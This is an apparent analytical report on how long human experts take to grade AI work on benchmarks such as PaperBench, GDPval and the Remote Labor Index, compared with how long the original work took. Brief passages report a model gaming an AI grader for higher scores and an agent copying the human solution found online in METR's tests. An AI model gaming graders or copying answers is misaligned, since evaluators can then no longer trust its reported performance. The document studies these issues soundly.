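Writing the grading rubrics was the slowest part of building PaperBench. Two research engineers drafted each paper's rubric and revised it over several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's original authors, working under a formal agreement, then checked it and cleared up ambiguities, often over several more rounds. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

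If the "many tens of hours" that each rubric took means 50, the 20 rubrics took about 1,000 hours. Grading one model by hand would take 720 hours, so grading two would take longer than creating the rubrics.

It would be hard to speed up this work by hiring more people. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, because the writer has to understand the paper deeply. They also tried language models such as o1, which were good at explaining and summarising papers but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. The models' long drafts were also difficult to review.

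A shorter rubric would take less time to write, but each criterion would cover more and need more judgement. The researchers expect that a more reliable AI grader could work with a less detailed rubric, and the same may be true of human graders. An expert in the paper's field might not need 400 criteria to tell a good replication from a bad one, although two experts working from a short list would probably agree less often.

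### Comparing grading with replication

The paper also gives some evidence of how long the replication itself takes. Starace and colleagues used CVs and a technical test to recruit eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one, and assigned them to papers they felt confident about. Four papers each received three independent attempts. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

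Four attempts continued, and one of them ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Dividing the assumed 12 hours of grading by these 48 hours gives a grading ratio of 0.25, which is close to GDPval's 0.19 to 0.27. The match is probably a coincidence, because both numbers are weak. The ratio would be 0.42 if grading took 20 hours and 0.83 if it took 40.

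Nobody finished a replication in the 48 hours, so that figure isn't really a production time either. The best human attempts scored 72.4% on Code Development but only 20.4% on Execution and 8.9% on Result Match. A complete replication would have taken longer, perhaps much longer, since most of what remained was getting the experiments to run and produce the right numbers. If it took 150 hours and grading still took 12, the ratio of grading time to production time would be 0.08, though a complete replication would probably take longer to grade as well.

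The 48 hours also include unattended computer time, which has the opposite effect. If half of the total was unattended, the participants actively worked for only 24 hours, and the ratio rises to 0.5. Graders do little of this waiting because the script has already run when they start.

The two figures also come from different kinds of replication. The 12 hours are an assumed grading time for partial replications that the researchers made themselves, some by modifying the original code, while the 48 hours come from people who started from scratch. PaperBench supports the claim that grading a replication takes a substantial share of the time needed to attempt one, but not a precise ratio.

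The researchers also graded snapshots of each human attempt from several points, to plot progress over time. Grading five snapshots at 12 hours each would take an expert 60 hours, more than the 48 hours of work being graded. Later snapshots would go faster, since much of the code would be the same.

### Later replication benchmarks

Later projects also split studies into small checks. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences and has 3,128 gradable checkpoints, or about 80 per study. That is roughly a fifth of PaperBench's average, although a checkpoint and a leaf criterion may not take the same time to grade.

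*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which AI agents write follow-up papers to recent work in the computational and physical sciences. Like PaperBench's rubric, its rubric is a tree of pass-or-fail criteria, but the tree has three stages, called gates, and a submission passes a gate only if it meets every criterion that counts towards it. None of the 135 submissions passed all three. An AI grader judged each submission four times, but a strict rule like this could save human graders a lot of time, because someone who only needed to know whether a submission passed could stop at the first failure. In PaperBench every criterion affects the score, so the grader has to check them all.

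*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) scales down both the task and the human grading. An agent has an hour to replicate one figure from a paper. A language model writes the rubric for the AI grader, which avoids the weeks of work with the original authors. Human experts read the paper, the original figure, the agents' code and a record of what each agent did. Without using a rubric, they then rank three or six attempts from best to worst and explain their ranking.

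Twenty people with a completed or ongoing PhD produced 117 rankings this way. Falck and colleagues paid £150 per task, or £25 to £50 per attempt, for a total of about £17,550, plus bonuses for people who completed five or eight tasks. They don't report the hours, but £150 would be very low pay for tens of hours of work by people with these qualifications. Ranking the attempts saves time, but it doesn't show how much of the paper any of them replicated.

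## Freelance projects: short verdicts on long jobs

The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours each, but a grader takes only 11.4 minutes on average to accept or reject an AI agent's version. By comparison, GDPval's graders averaged 109 minutes on work that took about seven hours to produce.

### The projects

Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. One client wanted five short animations to advertise a pair of earbuds. Another wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects.

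A few very large jobs raise the averages. The mean price is $633, but half the projects cost $200 or less. Half took 11.5 hours or less, while the longest took 450 hours. Freelancers reported times for 84% of the projects, and when they gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint.

The researchers' choice of projects probably made grading faster. They left out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and jobs that a grader couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as desktop software. They also excluded most categories of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs. Graders would often have accepted that work, and accepting work generally takes longer than rejecting it.

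### What the grader does

Graders first study videos and written instructions. For each project, they read the client's brief and look at the human deliverable to see what counts as a successful result. Then they inspect the AI's files. They do all of this on a website that the researchers built to display dozens of file formats, including 3D models, technical drawings and layered images, so graders don't need to install a separate program for each one.

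The grader then chooses one of three ratings and writes a justification:

1. The AI's work is worse than the human's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the human's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better than the human's work overall.

An agent's *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which it gets a 2 or a 3, after a majority vote among graders.

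Graders are told to think like the client, whatever their own taste. If the human deliverable has a small flaw or lacks a minor component, graders must forgive the same fault in the AI's work. They also learn to look for common AI mistakes, such as nonsense text in pictures or a house that changes shape between views. Fewer than 20 projects come with special notes, such as an instruction to ignore an extra feature that the freelancer added.

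One project, a jeweller's redesign of an engagement ring, helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics. The client wanted a differently cut stone, a new 3D model, and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. A rubric could list all of these. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* showed a version by Anthropic's model Fable 5 that looked much better than earlier attempts. On closer inspection, the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the ring was not professional work. A rubric would cover this flaw only if its writer had thought to include the shape of the prongs.

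Holistic grading is also faster when the work is bad. A grader who finds that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes can reject it immediately, without working through a checklist.

### Minutes per verdict and hours per agent

Graders also compare pairs of AI deliverables, so that the researchers can rank agents that fail nearly every project. They judge which of the two is closer to being acceptable and which is better overall, with the human version on hand for reference. This takes longer because there are more files to open:

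| | Accept or reject one AI deliverable | Compare two AI deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Requested maximum | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time | 11.4 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| One verdict as a share of mean production time | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Three verdicts as a share of mean production time | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Graders were asked to stay within the maximums, but a few went over. The maximums were the same for every project, however long the original job took. For a project of median length, one accept-or-reject verdict takes about 1.7% of the production time.

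Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for testing and have published the other ten. With three graders per project, the hours needed to grade one agent are:

**230 projects × 1 sample × 3 graders × 11.4 minutes = 131 hours**

That is a little over three weeks of full-time work for one person. The true figure may be lower, because the paper describes three independent evaluations in one place and "2 to 3" in another. If a third evaluator votes only when the first two disagree, the total is closer to 87 hours. Agents may also attempt all 240 projects, since the published scores match fractions of 240 but not of 230. For example, the best agent's 2025 score of 2.5% is exactly 6 out of 240. Grading all 240 would take 91 hours with two votes each and 137 hours with three.

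The 2025 study tested six agents, one of them in two setups, so accepting or rejecting all their work would have taken about 640 to 960 hours. Graders also compared the seven setups in pairs. There are 21 possible pairs, and graders compared a typical pair on 25 projects. At two or three verdicts per comparison, this adds roughly 300 to 460 hours. Comparing every pair on every project would have taken nearly ten times as long.

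Mazeika and colleagues don't report what the graders earned. The freelancers' mean price divided by their mean production time is about $22 an hour. At that rate, 131 hours of grading would cost about $2,900, compared with $13,100 at the $100 an hour that PaperBench assumes for a machine-learning expert.

Either amount is far more than the agents cost to run in 2025, when an AI deliverable cost an average of $2.34 to generate, or about $560 for all 240 projects. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for running Fable 5, or up to $36,000 for all 240, so running an agent can now cost more than having people grade its work.

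### Is 11 minutes enough?

For most of the AI work produced in 2025, 11 minutes was probably enough. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four types of problem, and a deliverable could have more than one:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

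Between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or had corrupted files, depending on how much those categories overlap. A grader can often spot these problems without specialist knowledge. Some of the poor-quality work was also obvious, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes.

Accepting a deliverable is harder than rejecting one, because the grader has to be satisfied with all of it. In one project, an interior designer planned a bathroom and the furniture for an apartment. The brief asks for three bathroom designs with at least three images each, six furniture layouts, 3D source files, and separate plans for lighting, plumbing, electrical points and floors. With about 30 files in each version, a grader who opened every file in both the human and the AI work would have about 20 seconds per file before reaching the 20-minute maximum, even without reading the brief. That is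 too little time to check an electrical plan properly. A grader could still fairly reject a bad set of drawings, but to accept a good one they would have to assume that the files they skimmed were as good as the ones they studied.

### What the 94.4% agreement means

The researchers revised the graders' instructions and checked their work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. With the final instructions, graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on whether to accept or reject a deliverable.

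Graders can easily reach agreement this high when nearly everything fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, without opening a file, would agree about 95.1% of the time, almost always because both rejected the work. The real graders may individually have accepted more than 2.5%, since the published scores come from majority votes. If each accepted 5%, chance agreement would still be 90.5%.

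If the 94.4% compares pairs of accept-or-reject verdicts, graders disagreed in 5.6% of cases, more than twice the best agent's success rate. So when one grader accepted a deliverable, another often rejected it. The high average mostly reflects agreement about obvious failures and is little evidence of how reliably graders can recognise good work.

Graders agreed much less when they compared two AI deliverables. They gave the same answer (one, the other or neither) 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether the difference was big enough to matter.

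### Checking the graders

Mazeika and colleagues made two further checks, not included in the 131 hours. In one, they audited every AI deliverable that graders had marked as acceptable, to remove mistaken passes. This was manageable because there were so few, and the published scores of the seven setups add up to only 27 successes.

They also looked for good work that graders had wrongly rejected. Two of the researchers graded one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no such mistakes. From this they concluded, with 95% confidence, that graders wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of the deliverables they judged. The 5.8% comes from asking how high the error rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 50 tries:

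**(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05**

That is reassuring about the general picture, because it rules out a large share of the rejected work being good. It's less helpful for the exact scores, because 5.8% is more than double the top automation rate of 2.5%. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the best agent's deliverables, its true rate would have been about 8%. Nothing suggests this happened, but 50 projects are too few to rule it out.

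The team checked every success but only a sample of the failures, so the 2025 scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate has risen quickly since the benchmark's release:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
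| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The October 2026 score comes from Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that publishes its leaderboards. The latest score comes from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, whose article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) cites the leaderboard of 10 November.

Some accounts, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's July score as 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had evaluated only 218 of the model's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so graders apparently accepted three of the remaining 22.

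Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a larger budget. It had also added a second AI agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These changes make it harder to tell how much the models themselves had improved since 2025.

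The grading method appears unchanged. People still make the judgements, and Scale Labs runs the evaluations. In July, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page still described three graders and the same three-point scale, and still gave the 94.4% agreement figure alongside scores six times as high as the best one in 2025. Neither organisation published new grading times, time limits or agreement figures with the July results, so it isn't known whether graders still average 11.4 minutes.

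### Why grading probably takes longer now

Besides longer grading times, Mazeika and colleagues predicted that graders would agree less as AI work improved, unless the graders were more experienced and had more time. The newer deliverables show why. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader could find the problem only by opening the 3D file.

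The reviewing agent probably adds to the difficulty of grading. It opens files and takes screenshots, so it should catch missing pages and broken videos, leaving human graders with flaws that are harder to find.

A simple calculation shows how much a higher success rate alone could add. If *p* is the share of deliverables that graders accept, then:

**average time = (1 − p) × time to reject + p × time to accept**

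In 2025 graders accepted about 2% of the work, so the time needed to accept a deliverable could have been 20 minutes or an hour without changing the 11.4-minute average much. At a success rate of 41.3%, it matters a lot:

| Assumed time to accept | Average at 41.3% accepted | Hours for 240 projects, three graders each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 178 |
| 60 minutes | 31 minutes | 371 |
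| 109 minutes, as in GDPval | 51 minutes | 606 |

At the old average of 11.4 minutes, the same grading would take 137 hours. The figures in the table optimistically assume that rejecting bad work takes no longer than it did in 2025. But graders who still follow the 20-minute maximum can't take an hour, so the total may be near the low end. In that case, they would accept work less carefully instead of spending more hours.

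Long projects could make this worse. The Center for AI Safety found in July that agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, so graders can't expect most acceptable deliverables to be small, simple and quick to check.

Auditing every success also takes much longer now. The best agent in 2025 had six successes to audit, and Fable 5.2 had 99. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take two hours for the 2025 agent and 33 hours for Fable 5.2. It isn't clear whether the team still audits every success. If it has stopped, some recent scores could include mistaken passes that the 2025 procedure would have removed.

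Acceptance by a reasonable client is also a narrower standard than it may sound. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and noted that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the index's graders are too lenient.

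### Writing the tests in advance

The Remote Labor Index requires new human verdicts for every agent. Scale Labs calls this time-consuming and expensive, and says it makes frequent testing difficult. At the 2025 average, accept-or-reject grading for the 15 entries on its July leaderboard would have taken about 1,400 to 2,100 hours.

*SWE-Lancer*, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, avoids repeated grading by using freelance jobs that software can check. It contains more than 1,400 software engineering tasks, also from Upwork, for which clients paid a total of $1 million. For the coding tasks, engineers wrote tests that operate the finished program as a user would, and experienced engineers verified each test three times. For example, a test might log in, enter an expense and check that the right total appears. In the other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between several proposed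 solutions, and its choice is checked against the original manager's.

Experts who write tests finish their work before the first model is tested. If writing and checking the tests took five hours per task, a hypothetical figure, 240 tasks would take 1,200 hours. Grading nine agents on the Remote Labor Index with three votes per project takes about as long, so the tests would save expert time from the tenth agent on. A complicated task could need far more than five hours.

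Tests like these work because a program either shows the right total or it doesn't. No one could write a similar test for whether a ring looks professionally made or an advertisement builds trust in a tree-care company. Tests can also be wrong in ways that affect every model, such as by rejecting a correct solution that the engineers hadn't expected. A human grader can notice such a solution and accept it.

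In UpBench, Upwork's own benchmark, experienced freelancers grade the AI's work using a rubric. They judge it on each of a job's 5 to 20 criteria and explain what is wrong, which gives the agent feedback it can use to revise its work, unlike a plain rejection. Grading this way is also more work. Someone who spent 11.4 minutes on a job, as the Remote Labor Index's graders did, would have a little over two minutes per criterion for the shortest rubrics and 34 seconds for the longest, including time to read the brief and write the feedback.

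## How grading time compares with production time

One verdict takes about 27% as long as the original work in GDPval, roughly 25% in PaperBench and 0.7% in the Remote Labor Index. These figures lie behind the three ratios:

| | GDPval | PaperBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production time | 404 minutes | 48 hours, unfinished | 28.9 hours |
| Source of production time | Task writers' own reports, checked by other professionals | Timesheets, including unattended computer runs | Freelancers' own reports |
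| Grading time per verdict | 109 minutes | 12 hours | 11.4 minutes |
| Source of grading time | Software log of first-time gradings | Assumption in a cost estimate | Average under a 20-minute maximum |
| Graders per deliverable | 3 | 1 (hypothetical) | 3, or sometimes 2 |
| Grading ratio | 27% | 25% | 0.7% |

PaperBench's ratio of 25% is by far the least reliable. It divides an assumed grading time by the hours people spent on replications they didn't finish, so it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

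Averages also give the longest jobs the most influence. For a job of median length, the ratio of grading time to production time is 36% in GDPval and 1.7% in the Remote Labor Index. These ratios differ by a factor of about 22, compared with about 41 for the averages. However, neither project has published a median grading time, and shorter jobs may well be quicker to grade.

### Repeated grading

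A professional who checks an AI's draft at work needs only one verdict, but a benchmark needs several. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine verdicts per task, and Mazeika and colleagues normally collected three per project. Starace and colleagues used an AI grader, so the PaperBench rows below show what one human grader for each of the three attempts per paper would have added:

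| | Grading time | Share of production time |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, one verdict | 109 minutes | 27% |
| GDPval, one AI deliverable (3 verdicts) | 5.5 hours | 81% |
| GDPval, one task (9 verdicts) | 16.4 hours | 243% |
| PaperBench, one attempt (1 verdict) | 12 hours | 25% |
| PaperBench, one paper (3 verdicts) | 36 hours | 75% |
| Remote Labor Index, one verdict | 11.4 minutes | 0.7% |
| Remote Labor Index, one project (3 verdicts) | 34 minutes | 2.0% |

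GDPval's experts therefore spend up to an estimated 2.4 times as long grading one model's work on a task as the original professional spent doing the task. The ratio falls to 1.6 if repeat gradings of a task take half as long as the first, or to 1.7 with the longer production time in GDPval's summary table.

Dividing production time by grading time gives the number of verdicts that take as long as doing the work. For GDPval that number is 3.7, so four verdicts on a task take experts longer than doing it. For the Remote Labor Index it is about 152, so grading 50 agents on a task, with three verdicts each, takes about as long as doing the task once.

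The difference is even larger across a full comparison of models. GDPval compared seven models with professionals' work in 2025. At 109 minutes per verdict, that comes to 114 hours of grading per task, or 17 times the production time. The Remote Labor Index tested seven setups the same year. Three accept-or-reject verdicts on each setup add up to four hours of grading per project, or 14% of the production time.

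### Reviews of AI-written code

Programmers routinely grade one another's work, so code review ought to be a good source of grading times. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a proposed change to the code, called a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the main version or ask for changes.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares this kind of review with automatic tests. It uses 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

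METR's own staff then checked 15 of the agent's pull requests for five kinds of fault: incorrect core functionality, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other poor-quality code. None was ready to merge, because that required having none of these faults and every pull request had at least three kinds. Even the four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own.

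METR gives no average time for these reviews. It does estimate that repairing the pull requests would take 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. METR calls these numbers very rough, and the staff who made the estimates hadn't written the original code. Repair time comes on top of grading time, because a reviewer has to find the faults before anyone can fix them. The 26 minutes is therefore not a grading time, even though it is a third of 1.3 hours, which is close to GDPval's grading ratio.

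In several runs the agent found the human solution online, so the staff also had to exclude those runs and inspect all the others on the same tasks.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems scored by unit tests. Four maintainers of three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models and 47 by people. Most of the AI pull requests had already passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which were which, although they may sometimes have guessed or recognised old code.

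The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, all of which the projects had merged in the past, so METR measured the models against 68% instead of 100%. Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. The maintainers were inconsistent about work that had been good enough for real use, which is one reason to collect more than one verdict on each pull request, but each normally got only one.

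METR's study could have produced better grading ratios than any of the three main projects. For every pull request, the maintainer recorded how long the review took and estimated how long it would have taken to write a proper version from scratch, so both times came from the same person and concerned the same task. However, METR publishes no average for either time.

The evidence of how much work the reviews involved is only indirect. The human pull requests changed about 17 lines of code on average, so there was often little to read. Even so, METR gave the maintainers only a random half of them to save time.

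The maintainers often reviewed several models' solutions to the same problem. METR checked whether this made them stricter or more lenient and found no sign that it did, but it didn't report whether they got faster. That would have helped show how much GDPval's first-time average overstates the time for later verdicts.

### Authors judging AI research on their own questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose graders who had just spent months on the question they were grading. The graders were researchers who had written two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about measuring and controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed.

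An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question but not its findings. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the results as conference referees would. On a six-point scale, they gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and the paper on data tables a 1, both clear rejections.

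Kirgis and colleagues write that this kind of grading requires "days on the review", and that they could therefore study only two papers. They don't publish the hours spent grading. Even exact hours wouldn't give a proper ratio of grading time to production time, because the months of human work went into complete papers, while the agent worked on one question from each.

The review form helps explain why the grading took so long. It asks for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, four separate scores with reasons, questions for the writer, an overall score and a statement of confidence. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on data tables, noticed that one section and an appendix described two different methods for producing the same result, and that both closely resembled published methods. This took close reading and a good knowledge of earlier research.

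The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Either could have lowered the scores, but the main objections were specific and serious. For example, the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. A reviewer with no stake in the question would probably have rejected that argument too.

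Ordinary conference reviewers may have only a few hours for a paper, and their verdicts aren't very consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues got more detailed verdicts by asking for much more of each expert's time. They saved some of that time by not sending the authors the papers from two earlier trial runs, which they thought too poor to be worth reviewing.

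### Long jobs and short verdicts

The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the best place to look for causes, because both projects measured their grading times. It has two parts, one from shorter verdicts and one from longer jobs:

**(109 / 11.4) × (28.9 × 60 / 404) ≈ 9.6 × 4.3 ≈ 41**

If GDPval's graders had spent the same 109 minutes on jobs as long as those in the Remote Labor Index, grading would have taken 6.3% of production time instead of 27%. The rest of the drop, to 0.7%, is because the Remote Labor Index's graders took only a little over a tenth as long to reach a verdict.

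The ratio depends on how long the finished work takes to inspect, as well as how long it took to produce. People spent 48 hours on PaperBench's replications without finishing them, yet grading one could take a quarter of that time or more. By contrast, a grader can watch a 30-second animation several times in the time it takes to read a contract once, even if the animation took a week to make. This probably explains some of the gap, since the Remote Labor Index has many visual and audio projects and leaves out most writing. Neither project has published grading times by type of work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

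The two projects and PaperBench also gave their graders different jobs to do:

| | GDPval | PaperBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which deliverable is better? | Does the work meet each of about 416 criteria? | Would a reasonable client accept the work? |
| Time limit | None reported | None reported | 20 minutes |
| Best AI result at release | Won or tied 47.6% of comparisons | Scored 21.0% | Succeeded on 2.5% of projects |
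| Human deliverable for comparison | Yes, unlabelled | No, but the paper gives the target results | Yes, labelled |
| Written reasons | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

### Accepting, ranking and itemising

At 12 hours, a PaperBench verdict takes 63 times as long as one in the Remote Labor Index. Even if the true time were only two hours, it would take more than ten times as long. A large part of the reason is probably that PaperBench graders have hundreds of criteria to check, while Remote Labor Index graders only have to accept or reject the work, although reading unfamiliar code would take a while with any method.

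Of the three projects, only the Remote Labor Index has average times for two different questions. Graders took 11.4 minutes on average to accept or reject one AI deliverable and 17.4 minutes to compare two. They also had the human version to inspect, so the averages were 5.7 minutes per deliverable in the first case and 5.8 in the second. The extra deliverable could therefore explain the whole difference. However, the time limit also rose from 20 to 30 minutes, or ten minutes per deliverable in both cases, so graders who paced themselves by the limit would have produced the same pattern.

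The papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied show more clearly how much grading time can depend on what the grader is asked. Both exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which was enough for the conference to reject them without a review, so someone deciding only whether NeurIPS could accept them could have stopped at the page count. The graders needed far longer because they had to judge the research and explain what was wrong with it. METR's staff likewise checked each pull request for all five kinds of fault, although one was enough to prevent a merge.

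GDPval and the Remote Labor Index asked different questions, but they also used different tasks, graders and time limits. These cases therefore don't show how much of the gap between them comes from the difference in questions.

### Quick rejections

Graders generally reject bad work faster than they accept good work. Nearly all the AI work in the Remote Labor Index failed in 2025, while GDPval's graders saw much better work.

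GDPval's figures provide a rough test of whether this could explain the shorter verdicts. Suppose a verdict against the AI also took 11.4 minutes in GDPval, and every model did as well as the best one, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. If *t* is the time for a verdict in the AI's favour, then:

**0.524 × 11.4 + 0.476 × t = 109**

This gives a *t* of about 216 minutes, more than half the time needed to make the deliverable. The other models won less often, so the true *t* would have to be even higher. An expert might need that long for a few complicated tasks, but it is implausible as an average. Quick rejections probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

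Bad work is quicker to grade only if the instructions let the grader stop early, as the Remote Labor Index's did. An expert using PaperBench's rubric has to grade every criterion. The two AI papers that took days to review were clear rejections.

None of the three projects has published separate average times for accepted and rejected work, which would show how large the effect is. In 2025 the Remote Labor Index had only 27 successful deliverables across all seven setups, so its average for accepted work would have come from very few cases.

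### Time limits

If graders kept to the 20-minute limit, the Remote Labor Index's average ratio could not have exceeded 1.2% (20 minutes out of 28.9 hours), however good the work was.

It is less clear whether the limit shortened the verdicts in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues chose it after preliminary tests and considered it long enough for most evaluations. The average of 11.4 minutes is well below the limit, which suggests that most graders finished without being cut off. But graders used 57% of the time allowed for accepting or rejecting a deliverable and 58% of the time allowed for comparing two. These similar shares may mean that the limits suited the work, or that people worked faster when they had less time. There is no way to tell which from the data, because every grader had a limit.

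GDPval's bonuses for completing more work may have put its graders under some time pressure too. METR offered its maintainers a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly, which probably encouraged slower, more careful reading. Without METR's review times, there is no way to check this.

### Reference deliverables and written reasons

A human deliverable gives the grader a standard to judge by but also adds to the reading. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both provide one, so its presence alone can't explain why their grading times differ.

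GDPval's graders don't know which deliverable a human made, so they have to examine both with equal care. In the Remote Labor Index, graders know that the human version is the standard and only have to judge the AI's. Judging two deliverables instead of one might double the grading time, but it is unlikely to multiply it by nearly ten.

Both projects also require graders to give written reasons. GDPval's are detailed, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't report how long its graders' reasons usually were. If writing hypothetically took half an hour of GDPval's average grading time, the remaining 79 minutes would still be about seven times as long as a complete verdict in the Remote Labor Index.

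Reference deliverables and written reasons may still add a lot of time in both projects. Measuring how much would require experts to grade similar work with and without them, and neither project did this.

### Measured and assumed hours

Differences in how the projects obtained their hours can't explain the 41-fold gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. If a typical GDPval verdict took only half as long as the first-time average, GDPval's ratio of grading time to production time would still be about 13%, or 20 times that of the Remote Labor Index.

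The source of the hours matters much more when comparing GDPval (27%) with PaperBench (25%), because PaperBench's ratio depends on the assumed 12 hours. Only GDPval provides measured evidence that grading takes about a quarter of production time, and the Remote Labor Index shows that the ratio can be much lower with other work and other instructions.

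## Why projects turned to AI graders, and what those graders cost

Grading all 646 PaperBench runs by hand would have taken one expert nearly four years, so Starace and colleagues built an AI grader and used it for the scores they published. OpenAI also released an AI grader for GDPval as a cheaper alternative to its professional graders. The Remote Labor Index still relies on human graders.

### The reasons projects give

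The most common reason for using AI graders is cost. Starace and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people check hundreds of criteria per paper, and they consider an automatic method necessary for PaperBench to be practical. Patwardhan and colleagues say they offer an AI grader because GDPval is expensive to run, particularly with expert graders. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents a software library for testing AI graders, says of AI evaluation in general that human verdicts are good but expensive and hard to collect in large numbers.

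Experts have to grade the output of every new model, whereas most of the work of building an AI grader happens once. Running the grader again also costs money, but the project doesn't have to recruit, train or schedule anyone.

Another stated reason is to let more people grade work on GDPval's tasks, which is why Patwardhan and colleagues made their grader public. They don't explain what stops outside teams from using experts, but recruitment is probably as big an obstacle as pay. Repeating the human grading would mean finding experienced people in 44 occupations, and OpenAI accepted only about one applicant in ten.

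In both papers, OpenAI also describes its AI graders as faster than experts, but doesn't say by how much. Hiring more graders gets human verdicts sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total hours, and the project has to train more people.

### Reasons that can only be inferred

AI companies may also want automatic grades for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can't score that many attempts. Even at the Remote Labor Index's 11.4 minutes per verdict, grading a hypothetical 100,000 attempts would take 19,000 hours.

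Neither OpenAI paper gives training as a reason for building its grader, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. Scale AI's research blog, *The Scale Research Team*, lists a September 2025 post, "Using Rubrics to Build Better Models", so at least one company connects rubrics with improving models as well as testing them.

There is better evidence that developers use AI verdicts to improve a model's work without retraining it. In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 write four drafts of a deliverable and used another copy of GPT-5 as a judge to help pick the best. Doing this for all 220 public tasks would produce 880 drafts. If an expert needed 109 minutes for each, choosing among them would take about 1,600 hours before anyone graded the chosen drafts.

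Using a grader this way is risky because a model may learn to get higher scores without doing better work. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in PaperBench's grading and would like to see AI graders tested on submissions designed to fool them.

Speed may also matter for safety decisions. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench with the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are the companies' policies for managing the risks of more capable models. A company about to release a model would find it hard to wait weeks for experts to finish grading. This is a plausible motive for automating the grading, but the paper doesn't state it.

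### How SimpleJudge grades a replication

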